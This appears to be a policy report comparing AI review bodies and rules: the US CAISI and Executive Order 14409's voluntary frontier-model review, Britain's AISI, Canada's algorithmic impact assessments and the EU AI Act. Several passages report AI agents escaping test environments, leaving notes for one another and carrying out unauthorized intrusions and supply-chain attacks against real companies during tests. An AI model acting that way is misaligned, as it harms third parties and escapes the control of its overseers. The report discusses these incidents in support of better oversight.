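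In late June the bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate. Like the bill to revive OTA, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft law that would combine the center's statute with rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Including the center in a law that the AI industry wants might help it, but could also delay it, because overriding state laws is much more controversial than funding a testing office.

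A statute would make the center harder to abolish and more awkward to leave without a purpose. It would not guarantee funding, as the cases of OTA and ACUS show. It also would not free the center's reports from White House control unless it specified who decides what to publish.

### The British institute

The British institute had an easier start. It grew out of a government task force that was already hiring researchers. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers, an office in San Francisco and an agreement to share tests and staff with the Americans. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. ABC News puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute receives around $80 million a year. Britain's AI industry is far smaller than America's, so the difference in funding has more to do with political priorities than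 with the number of companies to test.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the British institute's name. He said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, crime and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Some researchers regretted the narrower remit, since unfair decisions about jobs or benefits harm people too. But the institute kept its funding and continued to publish. The American center lost "safety" from its name four months later and also continued testing, so a new name is weak evidence that a body is declining.

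AISI has been willing to publish unwelcome results. On September 28, 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than the company's earlier models did. AISI has also disclosed a serious failure of its own, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test. It published an incident report, described changes to its security, and in October examined why one of the models involved, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack. The incident damages AISI's claim that it can be trusted to work safely, but a body under tight political control would have been tempted to keep it quiet.

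Ministers created the institute by announcement and changed its name and remit the same way. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate to make it more independent, but it still has no basis in statute. It depends on its department's budget, as the ARC did, and a minister could close it without the embarrassment of failing to carry out a statute. It survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, which is encouraging, though both parties wanted Britain to be a leader in AI safety. It will face a harder test when it gives a damaging report on an AI company's model to a minister who wants that company's investment.

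The institute also depends on the companies. It has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and works with Anthropic and OpenAI, but any of them could stop sharing unreleased models. So far, they seem to have kept cooperating despite AISI's criticism of their models. Companies get skilled testing from AISI at little cost, and refusing it would look bad.

### Does hollowing out describe the American case?

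The American center shows most of the signs. It lost two directors between April and July 2026 and had not replaced the second by November. It has published less since June, and its officials answer at least informally to the White House. The evidence on staff is weaker. ABC News mentions departures without giving numbers, and the three officials who were to move to the White House might still do similar work there.

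However, other evidence suggests that the center still has some capacity. Under the CAISSI name, and therefore after the order of September 29, NIST has announced new guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI systems. It has also invited comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives someone carrying out a task. The center may also be testing models and sending its findings only to other officials, which would protect the public to some extent if those officials acted on them.

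It is therefore fair to say that the center's leadership and openness have been hollowed out, but not yet its technical work. This may have been partly accidental, since someone who wanted to disable the center would hardly have given it a role in testing models before release.

This judgment would be weaker if the administration appointed a permanent director who stayed for more than a few months, put the center's relationship with the White House in writing, restored the description of its agreements with companies, or asked Congress for a larger budget. Steady staff numbers would also weaken it. The strongest evidence against it would be a detailed report on a new American model, published under the center's own name, that the model's developer would have preferred to keep private.

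## Voluntary review of frontier models in the United States and proposals to make it compulsory

CAISI tests models under separate agreements with a few companies. Since June 2026 the United States has also had a general, voluntary procedure for reviewing frontier models before release, which President Trump created by executive order. The order put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge of designing the procedure and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role.

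### The Biden order and its replacement

The previous federal rules for frontier models lasted less than 15 months. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023, relying on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The order required companies training models above a very high threshold of computing power to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and how the models did in safety tests. But no official could insist on testing a model or delay its release.

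Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, along with many of Biden's other orders. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the policies he ended as "overreaching and harmful". Trump needed only his signature to revoke the order, whereas Congress spent much of 1995 defunding OTA and had to vote on it by name.

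Trump returned to the subject sixteen months later, after Anthropic said in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. He planned to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says Trump had reportedly taken calls from technology leaders, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* mentions concern that the draft could make American companies less competitive. Trump signed a narrower version on June 2, 12 days after calling off the ceremony.

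### The procedure, step by step

*Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design the review. The Defense Department was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

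The agencies first had to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding a flaw in a program and using it to break in. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well or badly on them. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

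A developer can then ask the government whether a model meets the threshold, even while the model is under development. The director of the NSA decides. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but none of them has a veto.

If a model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The agencies must protect the developer's secrets during this time. The developer and the government choose the partners together. These might be power companies or banks, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have an equally capable model.

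The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as coming before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1. The government could have it from August 2. If officials found on August 20 that the model could break into a common web browser, they could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but the order would not require it to delay either release. The order also sets no minimum period of government access, so three days would satisfy it, and it doesn't specify how long trusted partners should have a model before the public release.

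The NSA director therefore has a lot of power over the label that determines which models the government asks to see, but the order gives him no authority to demand a model, require a repair or block a release. His agency also breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA could end up reviewing a model that it is also waiting to use.

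### What the order leaves out

The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to sabotage its users' work, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Britain's AISI tests for all three. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, describes a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety to security.

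According to the same report, the review could miss a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. The report also notes that the order provides no new money and does not make clear which organizations should do the technical work. Collecting companies' secrets on federal computers would also create a target for spies.

The order does not require anyone to publish findings. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge the NSA director's decision.

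The order sets no penalty for a developer that refuses. It expressly rules out using its review provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company that stayed out would lose the government's help in choosing partners and perhaps some goodwill. But the government has other powers over AI companies, and it used one ten days after Trump signed the order.

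### The June action against Anthropic

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company responded by shutting off access for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the unpublished directive covered any non-US national and cited national security authorities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

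For more than two weeks, the government had effectively acted as a gatekeeper. The voluntary review did not yet exist, so this was not a penalty for refusing it. Still, every other developer could see that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market without a public explanation. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how this might affect companies' willingness to comply with the order.

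OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that officials had received early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Both companies may have wanted to cooperate anyway, since they had dealt with the government's testers for some time. But these reviews are hard to call entirely voluntary, because the government had just shown how much it could do to a company.

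### A framework the public cannot read

On August 3, two days after the order's deadline, a White House official said the administration had finalized the tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The next day, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies at the White House to go through the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

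Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. A mixed group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review. They would keep each model in a high-security environment and log all access to it. The developer's employees would have limited use of the model during the review.

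The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, although the Chinese ones are among those that worry US officials most. This is partly unavoidable, because Moonshot AI and its Chinese competitors have no obvious reason to submit their models to the NSA. But American companies also release open-weight models, and some of them don't know whether they could submit one. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

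Officials reportedly asked developers to submit models as close to launch as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the public, because a model can change a good deal in its last weeks of training. But by the time the review begins, the developer may have been using the model internally for months. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident back to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent harm of this kind. The reported limits on employees' access would help a little, but only during the review.

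People who disagree about much else have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, said a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary.

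There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, but it is much harder to justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or how a company can dispute a decision. Publishing these details would not help anyone cheat on a test or attack a computer.

### Outside assessors

The NSA helps set the standard for covered models, and its director decides which models meet it. Iris Liu, a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, criticized this arrangement in October in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She argues that because the NSA does both, no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The director might designate a harmless model, which would take up its developer's time, or miss a dangerous one. The order may give the director even more power than she suggests, because the sentence that gives him the final "determination" follows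 a reference to setting the threshold. It could mean that he decides on the threshold as well as on each model.

Liu thinks the arrangement also gives companies little reason to volunteer. A developer cannot see the tests or check that the government applies them to its competitors in the same way. Developers might decide that a good relationship with the government is not worth the time, in which case the government would not see the models that concern it most.

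She proposes that the Defense Department hand the testing to federally funded research and development centers, nonprofits that do research for particular agencies under long-term contracts. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff who work on classified projects. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so they would not depend on AI companies for money.

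Under Liu's plan, the agencies would still write the tests. A developer would give its model directly to a research center, which would run the tests on an isolated network and keep full records. For each standard, the center would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the tests were inconclusive. The NSA director would then decide. Liu takes this division of work from FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk.

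The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which reprints the memo, includes her estimates of what this would take:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Testing, first year | $30–75 million |
| Testing, each later year | $20–50 million |
| Evaluations per year at the start | 15–30 |
| Technical staff | 38–58 full-time |
| Public criteria for trusted partners | $2.5 million once, then under $1 million a year |

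Liu presents the testing costs as a starting point, since only the Defense Department and the centers could produce a firm estimate. On her figures, an evaluation in a later year would cost between about $700,000 and $3.3 million. That is small for a leading AI company but large for American government testing, because even the lowest first-year figure is three times CAISSI's annual budget. Liu considered giving the job to CAISSI but decided it had too little money and staff to test so many models within 30 days. Congress could give CAISSI the extra money instead, so her other reason, that security agencies are unlikely to hand over secret work to a more public body, is probably stronger.

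The plan would make the assessors independent of the AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which would pay them and which includes the NSA. Liu admits that the centers are "not perfectly insulated". Their reports would also be classified, so the public would still have to trust the result. But a director who overruled the testers would leave a written record that members of Congress with security clearances could ask to see.

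Her other proposal is cheaper and easier to carry out. She wants NIST to publish the qualifications for trusted partners after inviting public comment. These qualifications might include a specific use for the model in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to keep the model from leaking, and a record of how the partner uses it. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and without published qualifications officials could give it to companies they already know. A small water utility may need the model more than a large software company does, but have no contacts in Washington.

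### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration continued to prefer voluntary arrangements in the autumn. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026). The accord was separate from the order he signed the same day to rename AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

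On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the administration's approach to AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he had met the companies' leaders the week before. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department also has a leading role under Executive Order 14409. The Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

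This group is much wider than the one that discussed the framework in August, and consulting it could bring in some of the people the administration had left out. But the task force's role is to coordinate policy, not to review models, and a president can dissolve it as easily as create it. Choosing Clayton also puts another intelligence official near the center of AI policy. Representative Lori Trahan had argued in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

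### Proposals for binding review

Trahan cosponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would place oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Several other proposals would replace the voluntary system or add to it. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft on transparency and security testing. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, a senior Democrat on the committee that oversees NIST, has proposed a framework for binding review.

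In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a more detailed plan for legislation that would apply to his own company. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block a training run it considered too dangerous. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

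Amodei's waiting period would address a gap in Executive Order 14409. The order's 30 days come before outsiders receive a model, whereas his wait would come before the company could use the model in its own AI research. If a model can greatly speed up that research, the company might build its successor before anyone has finished testing the first model. Evaluators inside the company would also have a better chance of noticing an incident like the one at OpenAI, which began during internal testing.

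The power to block training would be harder to use well than the power to block release. Officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist, relying on its developer's plans and tests of earlier models. This is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early in its development. A regulator that could also block release could at least decide again, using tests of the finished model.

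Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development, but Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want one. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. The bill goes well beyond pre-deployment review, because no reviewer could approve a banned system. It may still make a licensing law look moderate by comparison.

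### Capture, delay and China

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic can pay for lawyers and testers and withstand a three-month wait more easily than a small competitor can. A company near the front of the field can also benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. The suspicion is more reasonable because the heads of other large AI companies had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

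The plan would also burden Anthropic, because a wait that applies to much stronger models would mainly affect the companies that build them, and officials could block Anthropic's own training runs. Congress could protect small developers by applying the law only to models above a high level of capability. The present system is open to capture too, because a few large companies know the rules and smaller ones do not. Liu makes a similar point about trusted partners. Sacks's objection is therefore a reason to write a law carefully and in public, but a weak reason to prefer the secret framework. Sacks was reportedly one of the people who called Trump before the president dropped the broader order in May.

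Delay is a more serious objection. If a company built a much stronger model three times a year, waits of 60 to 90 days would keep its newest model out of its own AI research for 180 to 270 days a year. It could use older models in the meantime, but the loss would still be large. Delay can also hurt security, since hospitals and banks might wait longer for a tool that could find flaws in their systems. The order addresses this fairly well by giving trusted partners access to a model before the public, and a binding law could do the same. Legislators could also set a deadline after which a company could go ahead unless the government objected, so that an understaffed regulator couldn't hold up models indefinitely.

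Foreign competition is probably the most influential objection in Washington. American law cannot make a Chinese company wait. If its model has open weights, Americans can download it even if the company never does business in the United States. A long delay at home might therefore reduce the American lead without keeping dangerous models away from Americans.

How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the wait. When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it was clearly behind the best American models at hacking. One review of a few weeks would be unlikely to erase such a lead, but a three-month wait for every new generation might. Under the voluntary system, a company that hands over its model for 30 days could also lose ground to an American competitor that doesn't, whereas a compulsory review would delay both. The hacking incidents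 of July involved American companies' own models, so staying ahead of China would not have prevented them.

Thierer's complaint about arbitrary power applies to compulsory review too. A hostile administration could use a blocking power against a company it disliked, and some officials already disliked Anthropic. But the government can already stop a release without a new law, as the June directive shows. A statute could require officials to give reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals, which might give companies more protection than they have now.

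By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law, and the bills before Congress faced the same January deadline as the bill to revive OTA. Casar said in November that his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to *Reason*. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again asked for a pause, *Newsweek* reported.

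## Impact assessments required by law in Canada and the European Union

Canada and the European Union already require some reviews, but they leave most of the work to whoever builds or uses the system. A Canadian federal department must assess its own software before using it to make decisions about people. EU law requires something similar of public bodies that use certain high-risk AI systems, and places a separate duty on companies that develop the most powerful models. No central body like OTA carries out these assessments, so a government cannot end them by closing one small office.

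### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and has applied to new systems since April 2020. It binds most federal departments, but it is government policy rather than an act of Parliament. The Treasury Board, a Cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration, can therefore change it without a parliamentary vote.

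The Directive covers any tool that officials use to make an administrative decision about someone, or an assessment that contributes to one. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes software that only assists an officer who makes the final decision. The definition also includes simple rule-based programs, so it would cover a scheme like Robodebt.

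Before using a system, the department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risks and 41 about precautions. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, including 55 for questions about the data and 52 for questions about the system's effects. The department answers the questions early in the design and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers still match the system it built.

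The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the 77 points for precautions, it can take 15 percent off its risk score. For example, a system with 48 risk points, or 28 percent, is at Level II. If the department earns 62 points for precautions, the score falls to 40.8, or 24 percent, which is Level I. The department then no longer needs an outside expert, who might have checked whether the precautions were in place.

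The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. On risk questions, a department that has never looked for a problem can therefore get a lower risk score than one that looked and found it.

The main requirements for each level, from the 2023 text of the Directive, are:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
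| Risk score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
| Who may make the final decision | Software | Software | A human | A human |
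| Special approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, the department must consult its lawyers from the start, test for bias, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. A Level IV system also needs the Treasury Board's approval before launch. At the other levels, the department itself decides whether to launch.

The department also chooses the expert reviewers, who may be academics, researchers from campaign groups, contractors or public servants from elsewhere in government. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for a review. Reviewers check the questionnaire against the system's documents, but they don't have to repeat the department's tests. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with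 it. Their report goes to the senior official responsible for the program, who can reject the recommendations and go ahead. The department must publish the report or a summary before launch.

### One benefits program

Employment Insurance pays Canadians who have lost their jobs. When Employment and Social Development Canada receives new information about a claim, it may have to recalculate the benefit. New information has led to about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model for reducing the backlog on old claims. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program closes cases with no predicted change so that officers can concentrate on the others.

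The department gave the model 30 risk points. The maximum was probably 126, as in an earlier scoring table from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. On that scale, the score was about 24 percent, which is in Level I but only three points short of Level II. At Level I, the department needed no expert review, public notice or special approval, and could close cases without an officer looking at them.

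Several answers were matters of judgment. The department said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although most had recently lost a job, and that the model would have little or no effect on their economic interests. It supported the second answer by saying that the model was 90 percent accurate at spotting claims whose benefit would stay the same. A competent reviewer would have asked what that figure meant. It could mean that 90 percent of the cases the model closes need no change, in which case closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 benefits wrong. It could also mean that the model finds 90 percent of the cases that need no change, in which case the number of other cases it closes by mistake would be unknown.

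Nobody seems to have checked the form closely. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including one about people's rights and another about equality and privacy. It said the system would connect to other IT systems, but also claimed a point for keeping the information in a closed system with no such connections. It consulted nobody outside the federal government.

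The model may still belong in Level I. Officers check a random sample of the cases it closes, and they recalculate a benefit if the claimant asks about her file. But a claimant who is owed money has to know to ask, and at Level I the department does not have to tell her that it uses software. The best argument for the Directive here is that the department had to publish the form, so outsiders can find mistakes in it.

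### Evidence on compliance

Departments were slow to submit assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, written soon after the Directive appeared, cites a *Globe and Mail* report that the Treasury Board itself had submitted the only one so far. The Treasury Board said that departments were responsible for publishing their own results and that more would follow.

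There appears to be no published figure for the share of federal systems that should have had an assessment and did not. It cannot be calculated from Canada's register of government AI systems alone, which was first released in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the register lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies, and that 86 percent of them are for internal use. Many of these internal systems probably make no decisions about clients and need no assessment, so comparing the number of systems with the number of assessments would exaggerate how many assessments are missing.

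According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled the register from impact assessments, freedom of information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other existing records. So the government had apparently kept no complete list, more than five years after departments had to start complying with the Directive.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recognized that it needed better checks. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official confirm each system's compliance in writing before launch, and that the Secretariat publish a summary every year. The government amended the Directive in June 2025 to give senior officials more responsibility and strengthen testing and monitoring. When an official signs for a system, journalists and members of Parliament have someone to question, but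 the official still works for the department that wants the system. The review also proposed dropping the requirement to release source code, which would make outside checks harder.

The clearest numbers come from Ontario, which has its own rules. The provincial Auditor General's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the purchase of "AI scribes", which turn doctors' conversations with patients into medical notes. Of the 20 vendors that Ontario approved, five had not submitted the security and privacy assessments required by the bidding rules. Eleven had supplied no outside audit report or security certificate. Evaluators had also noticed errors, including invented information, in the notes from most of the approved systems.

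These figures show that a compulsory assessment can fail when the officials who should receive it approve the product without it. They do not measure how often federal departments ignore the Directive.

### Article 27, postponed to December 2027

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The Act's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess most listed systems before using them. The duty also applies to organizations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.

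The assessment must describe how the organization will use the system, how often and for how long. It must also identify the people the system could harm, and explain how staff will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment guide* explains that the organization must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The organization does not need the regulator's approval, so a city could submit a poor assessment and start using the system the next day, though the regulator might object later.

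As of December 2026, no organization has to do any of this. The duty was due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for the listed uses now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Article 27 is among the postponed rules.

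The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up regulators. These are good reasons to give companies more time to build compliant systems, but weaker reasons to let public bodies postpone their assessments. A welfare office does not need an engineering standard to work out whom a system might harm. The lack of regulators was a real obstacle, but public bodies could have completed their assessments and submitted them later.

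The amendments also lightened some duties. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists "greater allowances" for Article 27 assessments among the changes. A developer can already argue that a system that falls under a listed use poses no significant risk. Developers who do so must still register the system in an EU database, but with less information than before.

Other amendments made the Act stricter. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also notes that the amendments give a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most powerful models.

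### The EU's duties for the most powerful models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and a document on the French Sénat's website confirms that they were in force before the delay. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale, if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior. The developer must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. EU law therefore already requires some of what the American proposals for compulsory review would introduce.

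The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those CAISI has in the United States. But a developer does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model.

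The developer also writes the first assessment and knows far more about the model than the regulator does. The Commission's voluntary code of practice partly addresses this. Companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and, in many cases, to let outside evaluators test the model. Companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

The 2026 amendments extended the AI Office's supervision to many products built on general-purpose models, when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the product. If a national regulator asks the AI Office to act on such a product, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Four months is slow when a company may release several models in a year. A few of these products need an independent check before sale, and the Commission becomes responsible for that check.

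### What a duty can and cannot replace

Denmark closed its technology board by withdrawing its grant. Canada's Directive does not depend on a similar grant, because each department pays for its own assessments. Closing one department would not stop the others from carrying them out.

But checking the assessments costs money. The same small part of the Treasury Board Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, helps departments complete it and oversees compliance. If the Secretariat cut that staff, departments would keep publishing the forms, and it might be years before anyone noticed that nobody was checking them. The EU has a similar weakness, because its 2026 amendments call for enough permanent, expert staff at the AI Office but expressly leave the funding to the normal budget process.

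Legislators can also weaken a duty by postponing it, which attracts less attention than abolishing it and can be done more than once. When the EU did this, it gave its reasons and passed a law, which is more open than leaving a council's seats empty. Canada reviews its Directive every two years. So far the reviews have mostly added requirements, but a government that wanted fewer checks could use them to remove requirements instead.

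Effects that cross programs are the hardest to catch with this design. Suppose one department's software wrongly reduces a woman's benefit and records a debt. The tax office's software takes her refund to repay it, and a housing program then counts the refund as income and reduces her rent support. Each system might pass its own assessment even though together they leave her unable to pay rent. A system gets more risk points on the Canadian questionnaire if it connects to others, but each department still assesses only its own part. A body such as Australia's ARC can examine all the systems together.

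Supporters of impact assessments can answer some of these objections with outside review. In Canada, reviewers would be more independent if the departments did not choose and pay them. The peer review guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns that two departments that review each other's systems may appear biased. The 2023 text of the Directive allows a board named by the Secretariat to carry out reviews. If departments normally had to use such a board, they could not pick a friendly expert. Level I systems would still go unreviewed, so the Secretariat would also need to check a sample of those.

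Public registers are another answer, and they could help with effects across programs if they showed which systems pass information to one another. Das and colleagues found that Canada's register, in its present form, describes what the technology does but gives little information about the discretion, training and uncertainty involved in using it. They call the result "visibility without contestability". A reader might learn from it that a department uses a certain model, but not how to dispute the outcome.

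Independent audits have the best evidence behind them. The Auditor General of Ontario found that documents were missing and that the buyers had failed to insist on them. This was possible because auditors can examine files that the public never sees. But the audit came after Ontario had approved the vendors.

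## What closed these bodies, and which designs might protect AI review

None of the eight bodies in this table has ever been a gatekeeper. Four of them closed, and a fifth has lost much of its leadership and openness.

| Body | Legal basis | Funder | Main users | Power | Manner of ending | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, US | Statute (1972) | Congress | Committee chairs | Advice | Defunded in 1995 | GAO took on some of the work; revivals failed |
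| ACUS, US | Statute (1964) | Congress | Federal agencies | Advice | Defunded in 1995 | Reopened in 2010 |
| ARC, Australia | Statute (1975) | Attorney-General's Department | Ministers and officials | Advice | Defunded in 2015, seats left empty | New statute in 2024 |
| Danish Board of Technology | Statute (1995) | State grant | Parliament and the public | Advice | Grant ended, statute repealed in 2012 | A private foundation took over |
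| POST, UK | Decision of Parliament | Both Houses | All members | Advice | Still open | – |
| TAB, Germany | Parliamentary rules | Bundestag | Committees | Advice | Still open | – |
| AISI, UK | Ministerial decision | Science department | Government and AI developers | Testing and advice | Still open | Renamed in 2025 |
| CAISSI, US | Departmental decision | Congress, through NIST | Government and AI developers | Testing and advice | Open, but partly hollowed out | Bill to give it a statute |

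### How often governments close agencies

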